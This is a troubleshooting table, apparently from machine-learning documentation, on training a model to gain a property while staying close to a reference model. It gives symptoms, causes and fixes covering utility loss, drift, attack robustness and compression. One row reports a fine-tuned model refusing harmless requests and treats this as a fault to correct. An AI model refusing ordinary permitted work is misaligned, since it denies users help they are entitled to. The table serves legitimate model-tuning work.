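|---|---|---|
| Utility is low at every value of λ | The learning rate is too high, or the property really conflicts with utility | Retune the learning rate, then compare with weight averaging |
| The average holds but one domain gets worse | The clean data contain too little of that domain | Add unlabelled inputs from it, and retest on new ones |
| The model passes on one text collection and fails on another | The first collection resembles the training data | Broaden the clean data, and keep a new collection for the final test |
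| Accuracy holds but many verdicts change | Drift on close calls, or noise between runs | Run the original twice to measure the noise, then raise λ if the excess is large |
| KL divergence is high but answers hold | The model has become more or less confident | Check whether any user relies on its probabilities |
| Short answers hold but long ones get worse | Small changes build up over many tokens | Match on long answers written by the reference model |
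| Knowledge scores hold but harmless requests meet refusals | The clean data lack ordinary or alarming-sounding requests | Add such requests with normal answers |
| Drift is low but answers are poor | The reference model has the same fault | Drop those inputs from the matching loss, or use correct labels for them |
| The property holds under one attack and fails under another | Gradient masking, training on too narrow an attack, or a faulty test | Verify the saved failures, then train on more varied attacks |
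| The property disappears after compression, merging or fine-tuning | Training never simulated that change | Apply the property loss to altered copies of the model |
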